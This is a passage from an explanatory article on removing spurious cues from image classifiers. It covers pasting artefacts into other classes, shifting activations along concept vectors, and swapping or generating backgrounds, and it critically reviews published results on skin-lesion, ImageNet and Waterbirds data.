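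For an opaque artefact, *z* is the pixels in the original picture, and the mask gives α. A faint watermark is harder to isolate because the picture underneath shows through. If the same watermark also appears over a black area (*x* = 0) and a white area (*x* = 1), the resulting pixels are α*z* and 1 − α + α*z*. Subtracting the first from the second gives 1 − α, and therefore α. Dividing the first by α then gives *z*.

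Anders and colleagues cut their watermarks out by hand from pictures that SpRAy had grouped. Cutting by hand is practical when one watermark recurs in the same form, but thousands of different patches need an automated method. Nauta and colleagues reused masks that Rieger and colleagues had made with a program that divides each picture into small regions of similar neighbouring pixels, compares each region's colour with an average skin tone, and marks the regions that differ clearly.

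Some of these masks missed the rim of the patch, so Nauta and colleagues expanded them with an ellipse nine pixels across, which adds about four pixels on each side. This was mainly to help erase patches, because a program that fills the hole might extend any leftover colour and restore the patch. A wide mask is worse for pasting because it also copies a rim of skin from the original picture.

The thin lines and numbers on rulers are slow to trace. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues used 411 ready-made ruler masks from a public collection, with the matching pictures, and copied the marked pixels onto other images during training.

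### Where to put the copies

A pasted artefact must not cover the object that the label describes. Nauta and colleagues could discard the images in which this happened, more than a quarter of the total, from their insertion test. Training on such images would do harm, because a picture labelled "malignant" with a patch covering the lesion teaches the model that patches indicate cancer. A program that has a mask of the lesion can reject any position that overlaps the lesion and try another.

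The position should also be realistic. If real patches appear near the edges of pictures and pasted ones appear anywhere, the model can tell them apart by location. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues placed glasses at eye level and didn't rotate or resize them at random, since that could have left them at odd angles on the face. They did scale and rotate frames and rulers at random, because these can realistically vary more in size and angle.

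Many training procedures also crop pictures at random, which can remove an artefact in a corner. Anders and colleagues suspect this often happened to a small watermark at the bottom right of their carton images. If the artefact is pasted before cropping, cropping removes natural and pasted copies equally often.

### Why one template is not enough

If a developer pastes the same patch into 1,165 malignant images, the model can learn to associate that particular patch with cancer while still associating the varied natural patches with benign images. Cutting templates from many pictures makes this distinction harder to learn. Random scaling and rotation add variety, but a rotated frame is still the same frame, so they don't replace collecting more templates.

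Some templates should be set aside for testing, as Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues did with their frames and glasses. They varied the training templates at random but left the test templates unmodified to avoid unnecessary randomness in the comparison. Testing on separate templates only shows whether the model ignores new pasted artefacts. Real photographs that contain the artefact, where they exist, are a better test of whether it also ignores natural ones.

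### Which classes should receive the paste?

The artefact needs to be pasted into every class that lacks it, whether that is one class or several, at the rate worked out earlier. Anders and colleagues used a version of the ISIC data with nine categories, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign moles of one type. If a developer pasted patches only into melanoma images, a model could no longer use a patch to tell those moles from melanoma, but it could still use one to rule out the other seven categories.

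Pasting the artefact only into classes that lack it can also make the editing itself a cue. A hard mask leaves a sudden change in brightness where the patch meets the skin, and the patch's sharpness or lighting may not match the rest of the picture. In the ISIC example, all 8,973 benign patches would be natural and all 1,165 malignant ones pasted. A model that could distinguish natural patches from pasted ones could classify all 10,138 images with patches correctly without using the lesion. Those images make up 46.5% of the collection, compared with 41% for the original shortcut.

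Nauta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this can happen, although they erased patches rather than pasting them. They trained their second classifier on data in which artificial skin replaced the patches, and only benign images contained traces of this editing. To compare the two classifiers, they filled random ellipses with artificial skin in test images without patches.

| Share classified correctly | Before filling | After filling |
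|---|---|---|
| Malignant, trained on original images | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Malignant, trained on edited images | 86.8% | 79.3% |
| Benign, trained on original images | 53.7% | 55.9% |
| Benign, trained on edited images | 58.6% | 63.2% |

Filling the ellipses moved both classifiers towards "benign", but the shift was about twice as large for the one trained on edited images, as would be expected if it had learned to associate the editing with benign lesions. The difference is small, however, and Nauta and colleagues consider the results broadly similar. They see little evidence of a new cue, but warn that a more sophisticated classifier might find one. To prevent this, they suggest adding images with randomly filled areas to the training data.

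Softening the mask makes a paste less visible. If α rises from 0 to 1 over four pixels, brightness drops from 0.70 to 0.20 in steps of 0.125 instead of all at once. But softening doesn't hide differences in lighting or sharpness, so the choice of images to paste into also matters. The next table shows three options for the ISIC data.

| Where the developer pastes patches | Pasted patches: benign / malignant | Natural patches: benign / malignant |
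|---|---|---|
| 46.5% of malignant images | 0% / 46.5% | 46.5% / 0% |
| A random half of both classes, away from existing patches | 50% / 50% | 46.5% / 0% |
| 46.5% of malignant images, and over every natural patch | 46.5% / 46.5% | 0% / 0% |

If patches are pasted into a random half of both classes, signs of editing no longer indicate the class, but a model that recognises natural patches can still use them as evidence that a lesion is benign. Only the last option removes both cues, and it requires covering every natural patch completely with a patch from another picture. The model then never sees a natural patch in training, so testing on images with natural patches becomes more important.

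A control test can show whether a model has learned to use traces of the editing. The developer pastes ordinary skin from another picture into test images, using the same masks and softening as for the patches. If these pastes change the predictions in a consistent direction, the model is probably responding to the editing.

### The procedure

1. Count artefacts in a sample of each class, and use SpRAy to look for others. Inspect low-scoring classes too.
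2. Check with someone who knows the subject that the artefact is irrelevant to the label. Paste it into test images to see whether the model responds to it.
3. Cut out many copies with masks, and reserve some for testing.
4. Choose a paste rate for each class, and select training images at random to match it.
5. For each selected image, pick a random template. Vary its size and angle within a realistic range, and find a natural position that doesn't cover the object.
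6. Blend it in with *h*(*x*) = (1 − α)*x* + α*z*, using a soft edge, and keep the label.
7. If pasted copies look different from natural ones, paste over the natural ones as well.
8. Train the model, then test it with the reserved templates, with pasted skin as a control, and with real examples if there are any.

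## What can be done when the cue cannot be cut out?

Copying a cue from one picture to another is practical only if the cue occupies a definite set of pixels. A watermark does, but a mannequin's head looks different in every photograph, and a lighting style affects the whole picture. Researchers have tried two ways to add such cues to other classes. One is to add the cue to the network's internal representation of a picture instead of to the picture itself. The other is to make new pictures, by putting objects on different backgrounds or by using an image generator.

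### Adding the cue inside the network

A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new numbers called activations. A layer's activations for a picture can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. If pictures with mannequin heads tend to lie further along some direction than pictures without them, moving a picture's point in that direction should have roughly the same effect on later layers as adding a head to the picture.

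This direction is a *concept activation vector*, which Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find the vector for stripes, for example, a researcher collects pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets. The vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary.

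Anders and colleagues use this vector to build an artefact model for activations:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^{T})x + vv^{T}z$$

Here *x* is the activations for one picture, *z* is the mean activations of the examples with the cue, *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a point unchanged, and *v* has length 1. The formula removes the part of *x* that lies along *v* and substitutes the corresponding part of *z*. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes the same operation as moving each point along *v* until it reaches the average level of the cue examples:

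$$h(x) = x + (v^{T}z - v^{T}x)\,v$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = (1, 8). The average level of the cue is then *v*ᵀ*z* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.

| Activations *x* | Level along *v* | Distance moved | Result *h*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | +5 | (5, 5) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | +7 | (8.2, 2.6) |
| (6, 8) | 10 | −3 | (4.2, 5.6) |

All three results have a level of 7 along *v*. Their positions in the perpendicular direction don't change, so any core features that the layer represents there are unaffected. The third example already had an unusually strong cue, which *h* reduces to the average. (With *z* taken from examples *without* the cue, the same formula suppresses the cue instead.)

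During fine-tuning, Anders and colleagues apply *h* after a chosen layer *l* to randomly selected examples from every class, without changing the labels. They freeze layers 1 to *l* and train only the later ones, because *v* describes how the early layers represent the cue. If those layers changed, they might represent mannequin heads along a different direction, and *h* would no longer add the cue. The frozen layers still detect the cue, but the later layers learn not to rely on it.

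A-ClArC can refer to this method, which changes activations, or to pasting pixels. *Class Artifact Compensation*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute where several of the developers work, describes only the first.

### Finding the right direction

The direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which the cue moves the activations. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that most concept activation vectors come from the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the groups.

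Suppose the cue raises a layer's first activation by 1 on average and does not affect the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that the two activations have equal variance and, for reasons unrelated to the cue, a correlation of 0.5. A classifier can then use the second activation to cancel some of the noise in the first. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, gives weights proportional to (1, −0.5), which is about 27 degrees from the true direction. Adding the cue along the direction of these weights would lower the second activation, which the real cue does not affect.

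*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls this problem "directional divergence" and proposes a different vector. When each example either has the cue or doesn't, this vector points along the difference between the two groups' mean activations. In the example above, that would give (1, 0). Anders and colleagues used a difference of means in their logistic regression example, but for networks they trained a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier.

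As in the logistic regression example, the two sets of pictures should differ only in the cue. If only the pictures with mannequin heads show stoles, adding *v* to other classes would teach the network to ignore stoles as well as heads.

### Four artefacts at three depths

The choice of layer also affects how well SpRAy separates artefacts. When Anders and colleagues ran it on several layers of a VGG-16 network, the laptop and mountain bike classes had their highest separability scores at the input, and the swimming trunks class at layer 4. They concluded that simple artefacts, such as a grey border around the mountain bikes, tend to separate best near the input, and more complex ones, such as men's bare upper bodies in the swimming trunks images, at deeper layers.

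They then tested whether the same was true of unlearning. They fine-tuned the network on 100 ImageNet classes for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They added the cue with 50% probability, mixing the original activations and the added vector equally. They repeated this at layers 0 (the input), 4 and 10, and compared each network with one fine-tuned the same way without adding the cue.

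The four artefacts were a cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, a border around mountain bikes, a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas (a small wind instrument), and the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. On unmodified validation pictures, the networks trained with the added cue were as accurate as the comparison networks. In a fully pasted test, the researchers added the vector to the activations of every picture. The networks trained with the cue did far better than the comparison networks for all four artefacts, and at the best layer they were almost as accurate as on unmodified pictures. The best layer was the input for the jigsaw pattern and layer 10 for the mannequin head.

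However, the test added the same vector *v* that the researchers had used in training, so it shows that the network learned to ignore *v*, but not that *v* represents the artefact. In the ocarina case, the network passed the test, but its heatmap showed that it still relied on much of the coloured pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that the vector was wrong, either because the pattern varied too much between pictures or because the example pictures didn't capture it precisely enough.

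Heatmaps for the other three artefacts were more encouraging. The jigsaw network relied less on the puzzle-piece shapes and more on the panda's head. The mountain-bike network's response shifted from the border to the bike and rider. For the stole, both the comparison network and the network trained with the cue relied less on the mannequin's head, but the one trained with the cue reduced this reliance further and kept more of its response to the stole itself. These heatmaps come from one example picture per class, so they are weak evidence about the class as a whole.

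If the equal mix moves each point halfway to *h*(*x*), the first example in the table above would end at a level of 4.5 along *v* instead of 7. A network could then learn to ignore a moderate level of the cue but still respond to the full level found in real pictures. The test wouldn't reveal this because it used the same mix. Photographs of mannequins wearing other clothes would be a better test, because they contain the real cue and don't depend on the vector.

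### Swapping the backgrounds

When the cue is the background, it is often easier to cut out the object and paste it onto a different background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes AutoBackSwap, a method that does this for a whole training set after a person has labelled a few hundred pictures.

They tested it on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

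The method has three steps:

1. Separate the bird from the background. One person divided 287 images into a 16 × 16 grid and marked the squares that contained part of the bird, which took just over four hours. A small network learned from these labels and processed the remaining images.
2. Fill the hole that the bird leaves. An image-filling program completes the background.
3. Recombine them. During training, the program picks a bird, rotates, resizes and moves it at random, and pastes it onto a random background. The label stays with the bird.

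The network that finds the birds can mark too large an area, which leaves some of the old background around the cut-out bird, or too small an area, which leaves part of the bird in the background picture. Roder and Schweighofer therefore use a strict threshold to cut out birds and a looser one to erase them. In a separate experiment, labels that missed the edges of the birds made the results much worse, while labels that included too much background did little harm.

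This is counter-bias augmentation with the background as the cue. It puts real backgrounds from each class behind objects from the other. The backgrounds don't need to be labeled as land or water. The program picks one of the two classes at random, then a background from that class. About 95% of the landbird backgrounds show land, compared with 5% of the waterbird backgrounds, so each kind of bird appears on land about half the time. Because every training picture is a composite, traces of the editing can't reveal the class, as they might if patches were pasted into only one class.

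The calculation for matching rates predicts that the share of land backgrounds shouldn't matter much, as long as it is the same for both kinds of bird. Roder and Schweighofer's results fit this prediction. When they drew from all backgrounds equally, about 74% showed land, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed (93.1% compared with 93.0%).

They also removed the 240 images that broke the correlation, leaving every landbird in the training data on land and every waterbird on water. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images that include all four combinations of bird type and background.

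| Method | With the 240 images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Chang and colleagues' earlier method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Chang and colleagues' method also replaces parts of images, but it requires an exact outline of the object in every training picture. AutoBackSwap creates the missing combinations itself, so its score fell by less than one percentage point without the 240 images. The drop was similar with a vision transformer, a different type of network, which scored 90.8% with the images and 89.8% without them.

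However, Roder and Schweighofer chose the training settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data in the version of the experiment that included the rare combinations, then reused those settings for the harder version. A developer with no images of the rare combinations could not have done this. Roder and Schweighofer tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is still fair, but 92.2% may be optimistic for a new dataset.

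Results on other data were more mixed. On six versions of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 92.6%. It beat ordinary training on five versions and about matched it on the easiest. On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, and using exact outlines of the vehicles raised it to 90.1%.

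None of these benchmarks consists of ordinary photographs. Waterbirds is made of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so AutoBackSwap's training pictures probably look more like the test pictures than like real photographs. The method may also put objects in impossible positions, and it can't help with a cue that is part of the object, such as a mannequin's head on a figure wearing a stole.

### Painting new backgrounds

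An image generator can blend an object into a new scene instead of pasting it onto an existing one. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used one program to find the object from its class name, another to trace its outline, and the image generator FLUX.1-Fill to repaint everything else from a written description.

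For Waterbirds, they made four versions of every training image: two with water behind the bird and two with land. This does place the cue in the other class. Counting originals and new versions together, the share of landbirds on land falls from 95% to 59%, while the share of waterbirds on land rises from 5% to 41%. Sampling the four combinations equally during training removes the remaining difference. (The researchers' own table lists each new version under its original background, so it seems to show no change in the balance.)

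Yadav and colleagues combine the new pictures with two training methods. They first use contrastive learning to train the network to produce similar activations for two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds. They then fine-tune it with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever combination of class and background has the highest loss. GroupDRO requires a background label for every training image.

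| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 70.8% |
| GroupDRO, original images | 91.6% |
| Full method | 92.5% |
| Full method without contrastive learning | 89.6% |
| Full method without a balanced warm-up before GroupDRO | 87.7% |
| Full method with the same learning rate for every layer | 85.8% |

Without contrastive learning, training on the generated pictures did no better than GroupDRO with the original images. The two versions also differ in other training settings, so the pictures may still have helped. But changing those settings lowered accuracy more than removing the contrastive step did, so the gain from 70.8% to 92.5% can't be credited to the new backgrounds alone.

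The generator may also change the object. To limit this, the researchers paste the original object back into the finished picture with a softened edge, then discard any picture in which the detection program no longer finds it. This filter can introduce its own bias. In an experiment with foxes and wolves, judging by the final counts, about 90% of the possible fox pictures remained, compared with 78% of the wolf pictures. If the missing wolves were mostly small, dark or partly hidden, the network would have been trained on fewer difficult wolves than difficult foxes. The filter also checks only that the object is present, so pictures with unrealistic backgrounds can pass.

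### Generating more of the rare combinations

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates whole pictures without anyone having to identify the cue. It divides the pictures in each class into clusters that look alike and gives each cluster a new code word. It then trains Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce pictures from a class name and a code word. It generates extra pictures for the smallest clusters, since these are more likely to contain unusual combinations such as a waterbird on land.

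SAGE generates more pictures of the combinations of class and cue already in the training data, but it doesn't move a cue from one class to another. Each code word belongs to a cluster within a single class, and SAGE uses it only with that class's name. In Waterbirds, two of the clusters with conflicting birds and backgrounds had only 25 pictures each, which was enough. But the ISIC archive would have no cluster of malignant lesions with coloured patches, so SAGE couldn't generate more of them.

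After training on the original and generated pictures, the program retrains the network's last layer on a separate set of generated pictures, with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks, Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. The task in CelebA is to tell whether a person in a photograph is blond, and only 6% of the blond people in the training data are men. The task in MetaShift is to tell cats from dogs, with cats on beds and sofas and dogs near benches and bicycles.

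| Training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generic generated pictures | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With SAGE's pictures | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| With SAGE's pictures, last layer retrained | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The comparison with generic pictures shows that choosing what to generate matters, although the first three rows use a single random seed. Most of the improvement on all three benchmarks came from retraining the last layer. On MetaShift, no training picture shows a cat near a bench or a dog on a sofa, so SAGE had no examples of these combinations to generate more of. Its gain there must have come from something other than moving the cue, perhaps more varied pictures of each animal.

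The clusters are another source of error. Luo and colleagues found that the pictures in a cluster shared the same cue 94% of the time on average for Waterbirds, 98% for CelebA and 72% for MetaShift. They note that a small cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a rare combination. Because the generator draws the animal as well as its surroundings, its mistakes can also affect the core features. AutoBackSwap and Yadav's method avoid most of this risk by keeping the original object. A person or a second model can also reject bad pictures before training, as in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

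### When the cue affects the whole picture

Some images have no separate background to replace. The view of a chest X-ray, or the angle from which it was taken, affects the entire image. If one view is more common among patients with fluid around the lungs, a classifier may use the view to predict the fluid. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained an image generator to change the view of an X-ray, then added the altered images to the training data.

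They compared this with repeating existing images and with ordinary random edits, using twice the original amount of data in each case so that the number of images couldn't explain any difference. They tested three strengths of correlation between view and diagnosis. Training on the altered images made the classifier's predictions depend less on the view, without making it worse at detecting fluid.

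To check this, they changed the view of test images with a different generator. A classifier that had only learned to ignore the first generator's particular alterations would probably have failed this test.

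## Does the model stop relying on the artefact?

In theory, the artefact should not help a classifier trained on pasted images predict the class. Researchers test whether real networks stop using it by pasting it into test images and measuring how the predictions change. The results range from almost complete correction to no visible effect. In one case, the network trained on pasted images did worse than the original network on test images both with and without the artefact.

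### Two measures of reliance

Anders and colleagues paste the artefact onto every test image and compare the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the ordinary test set, where the artefact appears only as often as it naturally does. If the network gets 99% of ordinary images right but only 60% when every image has the artefact, the artefact lowers its accuracy by 39 points. After a successful repair, the two figures should be close.

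Accuracy on the ordinary test set isn't enough to judge a repair. Anders and colleagues point out that the cue helps the network on that set, so a network that stops using it may score slightly lower. But training that only made the network worse would lower the score too. They therefore also use heatmaps to check whether the network relies less on the artefact.

*Counterfactual bias insertion* is the insertion test described earlier, in which researchers count how many predictions switch class. It comes from *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, which applied it to a DenseNet121 network trained on images of skin lesions. The table shows how many percentage points each added mark moved the network's score.

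| Added mark | Average change, benign | Average change, malignant | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.0 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 |

When the researchers added a frame to images of 884 benign lesions, the number the network classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228, so about 22% switched. A prediction switches only when the score crosses 0.5, so this share leaves out even large changes below that threshold, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.42.

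The red circles were a control, since the skin archives contain none. On average, rulers had no more effect than red circles, so this network had probably learned little from rulers. However, the largest single change was bigger for rulers than for red circles.

Later studies by the same group also report the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of positive cases that the network finds):

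$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers calculate accuracy on clean images and again after pasting the artefact into them. The gap between the two scores can be small even when many predictions switch. If pasting the artefact turns ten correct predictions into errors and ten errors into correct predictions, accuracy stays the same even though the artefact has changed 20 predictions.

### Coloured digits

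Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on coloured digits like those they had used to test SpRAy, with 20% of one digit's images in a distinctive colour. To repair each network, they continued training it with 20% of *every* digit's images in that colour.

Before the repair, all the networks got about 99% of ordinary test digits right. On fully coloured digits, some lost little accuracy, while others fell to about 10%. With ten digits, a network that gives the same answer for every coloured image would score about 10%. After the repair, every network did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

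The colour had barely helped these networks on ordinary data. Only about 2% of the test images were coloured (20% of the images of one of the ten digits), and the networks already got about 99% of digits right without it. Colour could therefore correct only about 0.02% of predictions, which is roughly the advantage that Anders and colleagues measured. But some networks that relied on it lost almost 90 points of accuracy when every digit was coloured.

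Some of that loss may come from unfamiliarity. In the related experiment with SpRAy, the network trained with coloured 2s also lost accuracy on fully coloured digits, but it didn't particularly mistake them for 2s. It may have been confused by seeing other digits in a colour it had seen only on 2s. Training with every digit coloured would fix both the unfamiliarity and the shortcut, so the recovery doesn't show how much of the loss each one caused.

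This was also an easy test because the added colour was identical to the original, didn't hide the digit, and was the same in training and testing. Artefacts in photographs are harder to reproduce.

### Six artefacts in photographs

Anders and colleagues also tested pasting the artefact directly into the pictures, with the same set-up on 100 ImageNet classes as in their experiments with internal activations. They tried paste rates of 20% and 50%, and again compared each network with one fine-tuned on unmodified pictures.

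| Artefact | Comparison network in the fully pasted test | Effect of A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles | Accuracy collapsed | Recovered to about 50% |
| Chinese characters on cartons | Clear loss | Clear gain |
| Mannequin heads with stoles | Some loss | Slight gain |
| Watermark on garbage trucks | Slight loss | Very slight gain at best |
| Alibaba watermark on cartons | Slight loss | No visible gain |
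| Rounded corners on stole pictures | Little loss | No clear gain |

A-ClArC didn't visibly reduce accuracy on unmodified pictures for any of the six artefacts. But all the networks did worse in the fully pasted test than on unmodified pictures. Anders and colleagues conclude that pasting artefacts into pixels works for some that are very prominent in the picture, but may have no significant effect on others.

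The jigsaw result is the most dramatic, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers note that for many jigsaw pictures, the cutting pattern is the only feature that defines the class. A photograph of a panda with that pattern across it is arguably a picture of a jigsaw, so labelling it "panda" may teach the network something false. Accuracy on unmodified pictures would barely show the damage, because jigsaws are one class in 100 and getting them all wrong would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point.

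The Chinese characters are better evidence, because an object can be a carton without them. The heatmap for an example carton also shows that the network trained with pasted characters relied less on them, especially on the high-contrast right-hand side. The comparison network relied more on the characters and less on the cartons.

### Why a weak cue leaves little to repair

A repair can only recover accuracy that the network lost because of the artefact. If a network scores 70% on ordinary pictures and 69% in the fully pasted test, even a perfect repair would gain only about one point. The three artefacts at the bottom of the table left little room for improvement.

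An artefact might have so little effect for several reasons. The rounded corners are small and appear in only a few stole pictures. The Alibaba watermark is also small, so random cropping may often have removed it. It also appears in many other ImageNet classes, which makes it weak evidence for "carton". For example, if 10% of cartons and 8% of other pictures had the watermark, seeing it would multiply the odds of a carton by only 1.25.

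A network can also use an artefact without the artefact changing its measured accuracy. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a score of 9 for "dog" and 2 for "garbage truck", and a watermark raises the second score to 5. The network still classifies the photograph as "dog", but the same watermark might change the classification of a blurred photograph with closer scores.

This may be what happened with the garbage trucks. Anders and colleagues were surprised that the watermark had so little effect on accuracy. In their example picture, A-ClArC consistently reduced the network's reliance on the watermark, while ordinary fine-tuning mostly changed how it used edges across the whole image. The average change in the network's output would be a better test than accuracy, because it includes changes too small to alter the answer.

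### Frames, rulers and glasses

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues tested their version of the method, Targeted Data Augmentation, on DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B2 and a vision transformer (ViT). The first two are convolutional networks, which start from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a ViT compares patches from across the whole image.

They trained each network for five epochs at five paste rates, with a separate set of runs for each artefact. They then inserted artefacts they had kept out of training into about 7,530 skin images or 11,649 photographs of faces, which the networks classified as men or women. The table gives the number of predictions that switched, averaged over the inserted artefacts. The entry with a question mark is probably a copying error, explained below.

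| Network and artefact | No pasting | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, frames | 1,929 | 68 | 50 | 82 | 74 |
| EfficientNet, frames | 504 | 187 | 310 | 412 | 205 |
| ViT, frames | 5,014 | 187? | 161 | 116 | 87 |
| DenseNet, rulers | 142 | 77 | 92 | 78 | 87 |
| EfficientNet, rulers | 173 | 167 | 157 | 171 | 93 |
| ViT, rulers | 189 | 37 | 37 | 290 | 34 |
| DenseNet, glasses | 908 | 236 | 285 | 283 | 337 |
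| EfficientNet, glasses | 801 | 301 | 274 | 237 | 334 |
| ViT, glasses | 262 | 187 | 160 | 179 | 145 |

Frames had the largest effect before the repair and showed the largest improvements after it. Without pasting, a frame switched two-thirds of the ViT's predictions, all from benign to malignant. At a paste rate of 1, it switched 1.2%. For DenseNet, the share fell from 25.6% without pasting to 0.7% at a paste rate of 0.5.

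At a paste rate of 0.25, DenseNet's switches had already fallen by more than 96%. The earlier calculation from annotated images suggests that pasting at this rate would reduce how much more common frames were in malignant images from five times to about 1.5 times. So the frame rates didn't have to match exactly for the network to rely on frames much less.

The direction of the remaining switches helps show whether a network still treats the frame as a sign of cancer. Before the repair, 99% of DenseNet's switches went from benign to malignant. At a paste rate of 0.5, only 40% did, so the frame no longer pushed predictions mainly towards "malignant". EfficientNet improved less. Even at its lowest count of 187 switches, 92% went towards "malignant", so it probably still used frames as evidence of cancer.

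No single paste rate was best. A rate of 1 gave the fewest switches in four of the nine rows, 0.25 in three, and 0.5 and 0.75 in one each. The reductions of "two-fold to more than 50-fold" that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues report use the best rate for each network and artefact, so a developer who had to choose one rate in advance would probably see smaller reductions.

### Did accuracy on clean images suffer?

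Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the increase in errors as negligible, but their results support this only for some networks. The next table compares F1 scores without pasting and at a paste rate of 1, both on clean test images and on images with the artefact inserted.

| Network and artefact | No pasting: clean | No pasting: with artefact | Rate 1: clean | Rate 1: with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
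| DenseNet, frames | 88.2% | 51.9% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNet, frames | 86.6% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| ViT, frames | 88.9% | 32.2% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| DenseNet, rulers | 89.6% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| EfficientNet, rulers | 87.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| ViT, rulers | 88.9% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| DenseNet, glasses | 96.9% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
| EfficientNet, glasses | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
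| ViT, glasses | 97.7% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

For both DenseNet and the ViT, the score on images with a frame rose almost to the score on clean images, which fell little or not at all.

EfficientNet's gap between clean and framed images also nearly disappeared, from 12.8 points to 0.1, but for a different reason. Its score on clean images fell by 13.5 points, while its score on framed images didn't improve. If "malignant" is the positive class, and missed cancers and false alarms are equally common, this fall would double the share of cancers missed, from about 13% to 27%.

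A lower paste rate was a better compromise for this network. At a rate of 0.25, its clean F1 score fell by 3.3 points and its score on framed images rose by 4.8. Clean performance fell further at each higher rate.

At every rate, the ViT trained with pasted rulers did worse than the original network, both on clean images and on images with rulers. Before the repair, inserting a ruler lowered the F1 score by only 1.4 points, so there was little to fix. The repair lowered the score on clean images by 8.6 to 10.1 points, depending on the rate. The switch count fell from 189 to 34 at a rate of 1, so a developer who looked only at that count might conclude that the repair had worked.

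*Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2025), an expanded journal version, acknowledges that performance on clean images sometimes fell at high paste rates, though its abstract still calls the drop negligible. It suggests that the networks had adapted too closely to images with artefacts and recommends a rate of about 0.5. High rates could explain EfficientNet's results with frames, but not the ViT's results with rulers, where the clean score had already fallen by nine points at a rate of 0.25.

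### How reliable are the counts?

For frames at a paste rate of 0.25, the ViT's row has the same number of switches (187), the same F1 scores and the same share of switches towards "malignant" as EfficientNet's row. Only the share towards "benign" differs, and the ViT's two shares add up to 91.74% instead of 100%. Someone probably copied EfficientNet's figures into the ViT's row by mistake, so the true ViT result is unknown. The 2025 version contains the same row.

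The results for DenseNet with glasses at a rate of 0.5 contain a smaller mistake. The paper lists F1 scores of 98.78% on clean images and 95.59% with glasses, but gives the difference as 1.18 points instead of 3.19. A clean score of about 96.8% would fit the stated difference and be closer to the scores at neighbouring rates.

The researchers also write that every paste rate above zero reduced the number of switches, but in their table the ViT's count for rulers rose from 189 to 290 at a rate of 0.75. The counts at the other three rates were between 34 and 37, so the rise may come from a single bad training run. The paper averages over several inserted artefacts but doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

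The rows without pasting give a rough idea of that variation. Training adds no artefact in these rows, so the frame and ruler experiments should start from equivalent networks. But DenseNet's clean F1 score is 88.2% in one and 89.6% in the other, and EfficientNet's is 86.6% and 87.9%. These are presumably separate training runs, so differences of a point or so may be chance. The losses for EfficientNet with frames and the ViT with rulers are much larger than that.

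An earlier study with the same lead researcher raises a more serious question about EfficientNet. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) tested an EfficientNet-B2 they trained on real images without pasting. Their test set also had 7,530 images.

| EfficientNet-B2 | Clean F1 | Switched by frames | Switched by rulers |
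|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no pasting | 92.0% | 129 | 81 |
| 2023, no pasting | 86.6–87.9% | 504 | 173 |
| 2023, lowest count with pasting | 83.2% (frames), 88.6% (rulers) | 187 | 93 |

The 2022 network switched fewer predictions than any of the 2023 EfficientNets trained on pasted artefacts, even though it had never trained on them. It trained for up to 20 epochs, while the EfficientNets trained for five. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network is less likely to switch its predictions, even if its training data are biased. The 2023 study may therefore have started with a poorly trained EfficientNet, and longer training might have helped as much as pasting.

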